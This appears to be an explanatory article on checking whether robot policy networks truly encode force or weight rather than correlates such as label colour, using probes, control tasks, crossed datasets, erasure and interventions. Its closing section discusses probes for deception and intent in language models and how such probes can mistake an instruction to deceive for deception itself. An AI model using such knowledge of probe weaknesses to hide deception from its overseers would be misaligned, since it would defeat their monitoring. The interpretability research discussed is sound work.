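For TacitTouch, the most informative probe would compare the student of the touch-equipped teacher with the student of the touchless one. Both students have the same architecture and inputs, so researchers could train the same linear probe on the same layer of each to predict the force on the fingers in new recordings, with the simulator supplying the correct values. If the probe scored clearly higher on the student of the touch-equipped teacher, that would show that touch in training had made force more decodable. Researchers would also need to probe that teacher, because its action layers may encode only the decision to slow down, in which case copying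 them would not teach the student about force.

Researchers could also train a separate network to predict the touch reading from the same images the student receives. In Grasp Classify, if the network's predictions distinguished the two kinds of cylinder, the information was in the images and the student's training had failed to use it. If they didn't, researchers could retrain the network on full-size images to see whether shrinking had removed the texture.

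## How can one check that a policy has learned force and not a correlate?

A probe that recovers force from a policy's activations may be detecting something that only correlates with force. Researchers can narrow down the possible explanations with a series of checks, each testing one that the earlier checks left open.

Suppose a robot has trained on 1,000 drink cans, half of them full and half empty. The labels are red on 475 of the full cans and 25 of the empty ones, and blue on the rest. Colour therefore predicts weight in 95% of cases. A second, crossed set has 100 cans of each of the four combinations of colour and weight, so colour does not predict weight there.

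The table shows the result each test should give for two policies just after the gripper has begun to lift. The first policy's activations contain only the label's colour. The second's contain only an estimate of weight that is based on how far the arm sags and is right 90% of the time, whatever the colour.

| Test | Policy that encodes only colour | Policy that encodes only weight |
|---|---|---|
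| Probe for weight, ordinary cans | 95% right | 90% right |
| Probe for weight, crossed cans | 50% right | 90% right |
| Replace a full can with an empty one of the same colour | Same grip | Looser grip |
| Erase whatever separates full from empty crossed cans | Nothing to erase | Same grip for full and empty |
| Hand over a 500-gram can | Grip depends on the label | Firmer grip, if the estimate is graded |

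On ordinary cans, the policy that knows nothing about weight gets the better score.

### Could the inputs reveal the weight?

Before probing the policy, researchers can train a separate network to predict the true weight from the policy's inputs, as Tan and colleagues did for stiffness. Each colour should have equal numbers of full and empty cans, so that colour doesn't help. Before the lift, the network should be right half the time, because full and empty cans of the same colour look the same. During the lift, it should do better if the arm is soft enough to sag visibly under a full can.

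As with the force-estimating networks, a high score shows only that the information is available. A low score is inconclusive unless it can be shown from the physics that both weights produce identical inputs. The result also helps interpret the policy's behaviour. If the policy chooses the right grip for crossed cans before lifting them, the experimenters have overlooked a cue.

### Does the probe beat simpler explanations?

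The next step is to compare a probe on the activations with probes on simpler data: the raw pixels, the time since the start of the task and the gripper's opening. If the robot always handled the full cans first, time alone would predict the weight. The gripper's opening should not predict it here because all the cans have the same width. A probe on the pixels could score up to 95% by detecting red, and the same score from the activations would then be no evidence that the policy had learned the weight.

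A probe on the policy's features can also outscore a probe on the raw pixels even if the policy hasn't learned force. In changing light, a simple pixel probe might recognise the colours only well enough to score 85%, while the policy's vision network corrects for the lighting and allows a probe on its features to score 95%. The extra ten points would come from better colour recognition.

Another worry is that a flexible probe learns the answers by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, a language network, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech. As a control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising which word has which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real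 task minus its accuracy on the control task:

- A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points.
- A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points.

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the second can learn nearly any labelling, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks because they assume that activations can't contain the information needed for a random labelling. If the activations identify a word, they also contain what a probe needs to look up that word's label. One probe in the paper scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise.

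For the cans, a control task would give each can a random label, "full" or "empty", and use it for every image of that can. If all the test cans are new, memorisation can't help and the control score falls to 50%. This kind of control detects memorisation but not correlates, so the colour probe still has a higher selectivity (45 points) than the weight probe (40 points).

Another control tests for a correlate that researchers already suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a language model's written reasoning would succeed. Success depended partly on the activation's position in the text, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls, so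 they had detected more than position.

In the can example, one would shuffle the weight labels among cans of the same colour. Red cans would still be labelled "full" 95% of the time, so the colour probe would score 95% on both the real and the shuffled labels. The weight probe's score would fall from 90% to about 82%. This test requires no new recordings, but someone must first suspect that colour is a correlate.

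### Crossing the correlate with the quantity

On the crossed set, the colour probe correctly classifies every red full can and blue empty can and misclassifies all the others. Researchers who can't build a crossed set can check the 50 exceptions in the ordinary set. The colour probe misclassifies all of them, and the weight probe classifies about 45 correctly.

A probe can score low on crossed cans even when the network encodes weight, because real networks probably encode both colour and weight, and the probe may follow colour. Suppose the activations contain the colour and also the weight estimate that is right 90% of the time. On ordinary cans, colour is right and the estimate wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, while the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The best probe for ordinary cans therefore follows colour whenever the two disagree, and it scores 50% on the crossed set. Detecting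 the weight requires a second probe, trained on some of the crossed cans and tested on the rest, where it would score 90%.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on real VLAs in *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, though for visible positions rather than force. In ordinary recordings of a robot opening a drawer, the arm moves with the drawer, so the arm's pose predicts how far the drawer is open. The researchers trained linear probes on such recordings, then combined six drawer positions with four arm poses.

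With SmolVLA, a small VLA with openly available weights, the probe's average error was 5.6 millimetres on ordinary recordings and 74 millimetres on the crossed ones. Kim and colleagues also calculated the gain, which is the change in the predicted position divided by the change in the true one. A faithful probe has a gain of 1, but this one had a gain of 0.18, so opening the drawer another 100 millimetres with the arm held still would change the prediction by only about 18 millimetres. For the rotation of a tap, the gain was 0.02.

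Some of the error may come from the unusual scenes rather than reliance on the arm. The pattern also didn't hold for a mug that could stand anywhere, because the probe was already inaccurate on ordinary recordings. When Kim and colleagues replaced 36 ordinary training images with 36 crossed ones, the error fell on crossed scenes and rose on ordinary ones. The low gain therefore applies to a probe trained on ordinary data, and the drawer's position may still be decodable from the VLA. A related test, the inductive bias probe, measures which quantity a network relies on when it learns something new.

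### Changing the object and watching the robot

A probe can pass all these tests even if the policy ignores what the probe detects. The most direct check is to change the object and observe the policy's actions. An experimenter can replace a full can with an empty one of the same colour, or change the label and keep the weight. If the grip changes with the weight but not with the label, the policy uses something that weight affects. The test doesn't show whether that is the sag, a slip or a joint reading.

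*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) combined probes with a test of this kind. Across seven VLAs, linear probes on the activations for the objects' names identified the heavier of two objects about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 supplied the correct answers by comparing the objects by name, so the probes only had to recover what such objects typically weigh.

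Xu then made familiar objects heavier in simulation. The mass of a milk carton rose from 31.7 to 308.9 grams, and the instruction changed from "the milk" to "the full carton of milk". Mugs and bowls kept their usual instruction but visibly contained coffee or soup. Xu compared the policy's first ten commands after the grasp with those for the original object, and divided the difference by the normal variation between runs. A ratio of 1 means the policy lifted the heavy object as it would have lifted the light one.

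Most of the ratios for the six policies tested were close to 1. SmolVLA's ratio for vertical movement was 1.38 with "full carton of milk", 1.35 with "empty carton of milk" and 1.40 with "carton of milk", so it was reacting to the wording. Two other VLAs, π0-FAST and VLA-JEPA, lifted faster when they saw the coffee or soup, whereas people lift heavy objects more slowly.

These results concern how policies anticipate an object's weight. For three of the policies, Xu kept only commands planned before the weight could affect the images or joint readings, so the comparison doesn't show how they would respond to a sagging arm. During training, the simulator also made every object's mass proportional to its volume, so the demonstrations gave the policies no reason to learn what "full" implies for a lift.

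### Erasing and editing the encoded quantity

Researchers can also intervene inside the network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed a method for language networks:

1. Train a linear probe to predict a property from the activations.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses, so that the activations no longer vary along them.
3. Repeat with new probes until none does better than always giving the most common answer.
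4. Pass the edited activations through the rest of the network and measure how its output changes.

Removing anything from a network can damage it, so the researchers compared the result with that of removing the same number of random directions. They also gave the network the correct value of the removed property and retrained its output layer. If performance recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the damage.

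Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT, a network that predicts words from their context. Probes could decode a word's part of speech with 92.3% accuracy, and erasing that information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting the word from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing random directions instead cut BERT's accuracy only to 89.7%. Probes could also decode whether a word begins a phrase, with 85.1% accuracy, but erasing this left word prediction unchanged at about 94%. They found no significant correlation between how well a probe could decode a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it.

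Erasure becomes hard to interpret when it removes too much. In one study, erasing grammatical relations meant removing 738 of the activations' 768 directions, and removing as many random directions harmed the model nearly as much.

The directions to erase should come from a probe trained on crossed cans, whose colour does not predict their weight. A probe trained on ordinary cans mostly finds colour. If the policy grips by colour, erasing that probe's directions will change its grip, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it uses weight. Erasing the directions found with crossed cans should remove the difference in grip between full and empty cans but leave any difference between red and blue ones. This erasure can still miss weight that is encoded nonlinearly or in another part of the network.

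Editing the activations tests a more specific prediction, that changing them from "empty" to "full" should tighten the grip by about as much as a full can requires. Interpreting the direction of the response requires care, since MolmoBot turned its wrist in the opposite direction to the edit when researchers changed its estimate of the wrist's angle.

### Read but not used?

Tests of what a policy's activations encode can easily mislead, as work on robot instructions shows. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (March 2026), Grant, Zhao and Wang reported that activations distinguished between instructions with 99.3% accuracy, while the robots' behaviour stayed the same. Policies given an empty instruction succeeded about as often as those given the right one, and the paper concluded that "the language pathway is read but not used".

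Grant and colleagues (2026) qualified this in a later version with more than 420,000 runs. Probes could still identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. But an empty instruction cut π0.5's success from 92.6% to 5.8% on the "Goal" tasks of LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. The policy therefore uses the instruction when the scene alone doesn't show what to do, as in these tasks, although not always correctly. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

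*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 by cutting connections inside the network. An instruction can influence the actions directly, or indirectly by changing how the network processes the images. Cutting both routes had much the same effect as giving the model an empty instruction.

| LIBERO tasks | Normal success, Grant and colleagues | Empty instruction | Normal success, Shi and colleagues | Both routes cut |
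|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% | 96.0% | 10.5% |
| Object | 91.0% | 31.6% | 99.5% | 46.0% |
| Spatial | 91.0% | 55.0% | 98.5% | 70.5% |
| Long | 86.4% | 56.6% | 93.5% | 71.5% |

Two different methods show that the same tasks depend most on the instruction. But when Shi and colleagues cut only the direct route, success on the Goal tasks stayed at 96.5%, which on its own would wrongly suggest that the instruction didn't matter.

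A collapse in success after a cut doesn't prove that the policy needed the missing information. On the Long tasks, success fell to 39.0% when only the direct route was cut and to zero when only the indirect route was cut, but it was 71.5% when both were cut. Cutting only one route may leave the network with a combination of signals that didn't occur in training. Shi and colleagues caution that their cuts test only whether a connection is necessary under that particular intervention.

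The same problems would arise with force. If every red can in a test is full, erasing the encoded weight may not change the grip, because colour still determines it. The policy might still use weight when the colour is hidden. Researchers who claim that a policy doesn't use a quantity should therefore state which scenes they tested and which routes they cut.

### Testing beyond the training range

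The policy in the example has handled only two weights, so it could pass every test so far by using two categories, "full" and "empty", without representing weight as a continuous quantity. A 500-gram can would test for this. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, the can needs 4.9 newtons per finger, so a policy that grips everything "full" with 4 newtons will drop it.

Testing outside the training range can distinguish policies that look the same within it. In *How Force Enters Matters*, Lee (2026) trained a robot to lower a suction cup onto a stack of cases that hold battery cells. The contact force must not exceed 15 newtons, and the camera can't show the stack's height precisely enough, so the robot has to stop when it detects contact. One policy received raw force and torque readings. The other received a few values calculated from those readings, including the size of the force. A separate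 layer used these values to scale the policy's representation of the robot's state. Both policies imitated demonstrations not used in training about equally well.

Lee then kept the images fixed and replaced the force readings with stronger ones. At 8 newtons, close to the peak forces in the demonstrations, the policy with raw readings cancelled 36% of its commanded descent and the other policy cancelled 31%. At 12 newtons, the policy with raw readings cancelled less, 28%, while the other cancelled 115%, so it backed away.

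Lee attributes the stronger braking to the design of the added layer, in which a larger force value automatically has a larger effect. The braking is the right response, but it doesn't show that the policy learned mechanics.

On the real robot, the policy with raw readings exceeded 15 newtons in all three attempts. A policy with the added layer stopped by itself in all nine attempts, with a median peak of 2.5 newtons. However, this was a separately trained version, and a simulated reading of 12 newtons reduced its descent by only 13%. Lee credits much of its success to a slow, careful approach learned from the demonstrations. So a policy can keep forces low without responding strongly to force.

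### What success rates can't separate

*Position* (Chen, Manchester and Chen, June 2026) argues that nobody can currently verify whether VLAs reason about physics. It divides a policy's work into understanding the task and deciding how to move given mass, friction and contact. A policy can succeed by doing both well, or because the test is similar enough to its training data, so a higher success rate doesn't show which of these improved. It also doesn't show where an ability came from, since an object missing from the robot's training data may have appeared in the internet images used for earlier training.

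Xu's results support the first point. SmolVLA's success fell from 71% to 12% when the closed containers became full and heavy, but most of that drop seems not to be due to the added weight, because rewording the instruction without adding any mass lowered success nearly as much. For every policy tested, the added mass lowered success by at most 8 percentage points more than the "empty" wording did.

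The same experiment also shows that the problem is solvable, because a control with new wording and the old mass separated the two causes. Chen and colleagues propose such controlled comparisons themselves, so their argument applies to common benchmarks and not to VLAs as such. Some benchmarks already separate some of the possible causes of failure. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) scored whether a robot went for the right object (its intention) separately from whether it completed the task. Most VLAs went for the right object in 80% to 100% of trials but completed the task far less often. *LangGap* (2026) changed only the instructions and found that π0.5's success fell from 93.8% to 21.4%. Intention scores still don't explain why the execution failed. The robot could have misjudged the weight or just moved clumsily.

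Static images and text contain information about what things usually weigh, as Xu found with probes. This weakens the argument's claim that training on them cannot, even in principle, teach a model about mass or friction, though the claim holds for two identical-looking cans with different contents. VLAs also train on robot data, and some receive joint readings. Together with past commands, these readings let a policy sort identical-looking objects on a conveyor belt by weight.

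Chen and colleagues suggest asking a robot for "the heavier cup" and scoring its choice and its handling separately. If the cups look the same, the robot has to lift them before it can choose. A wrong choice could mean that it didn't understand "heavier" or that it never learned to compare weights by lifting.

### When a correlate is good enough

A company that only wants its cans moved might reasonably prefer the policy that relies on colour. That policy misjudges 50 of 1,000 ordinary cans, while the policy that estimates weight misjudges 100. Relying on colour is more accurate as long as colour matches weight in more than 90% of cases.

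Relying on colour to judge weight makes sense when someone controls the link between them, such as a factory that puts a red label on every can it fills. The factory would also need to notice when the link breaks, perhaps by weighing a sample of cans each day. Finally, mistakes must do little harm, or a separate system must catch them, like the external limit that stopped Lee's robot when the force exceeded 15 newtons. A home robot meets none of these conditions with drink cans, because nobody controls what is in the fridge and an empty can looks like a full one.

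Physical cues are also reliable only within limits. For example, the gap between commanded and actual position that Xu and colleagues measured depends on the arm's pose. But we can use mechanics to predict when such a cue will fail, whereas we can't tell from a red label when the factory will change its supplier.

### Concepts that no sensor measures

All these checks require knowing the true weight or force, which a scale or force sensor can measure. Researchers also build probes for truthfulness and intent in language models, but there the correct answer is much harder to obtain. They can look up whether a statement is true, but a model is dishonest only if it asserts something it represents as false. No instrument measures that, or the model's intent, independently of the model.

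The labels for such probes therefore often come from how the researchers set up the situation. Suppose they instruct a model to deceive in half of the examples and to be honest in the other half. A probe that separates the two halves may have detected deception, or only the instruction to deceive, which is a correlate like the red label.

Control tasks offer limited protection against mistaking a correlate for the target property. The colour probe has a selectivity of 45 points but detects no weight at all, which contradicts the claim in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the target property. It is more informative to shuffle labels within groups that share a suspected correlate, as the study of written reasoning did with position. For deception, one could shuffle the labels among prompts with similar wording.

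Crossing works for the truth of factual statements, because researchers can vary the topic, wording and instruction independently of the facts. Crossing is harder for intent, because the set would need cases where a model deceives without being instructed to, and researchers would have to know which cases those are.

Erasure and editing don't require a correct label for each new case, because they measure how the model behaves afterward. If erasing a supposed "deception" direction doesn't change the answers in situations that reward lying, the model probably doesn't rely on that direction there. If the answers do change, the direction matters, but it could still represent something else, such as the tone of the prompt.

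Researchers can also predict something observable instead of the hidden concept. The study of written reasoning labelled each activation by whether the transplant worked, so nobody had to decide whether the activation contained "reasoning". Similarly, a probe for dishonesty could predict whether a model will change its answer when it no longer benefits from lying. Researchers can check that prediction, although a model might also change its answer for reasons other than dishonesty.

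Researchers can calibrate a force estimate with known weights. A 500-gram can weighs 1.4 times as much as a 350-gram one, so they know how much the estimate should rise. They can't do the same for intent to deceive, because they have no independent scale for measuring whether one case involves 1.4 times as much intent as another.
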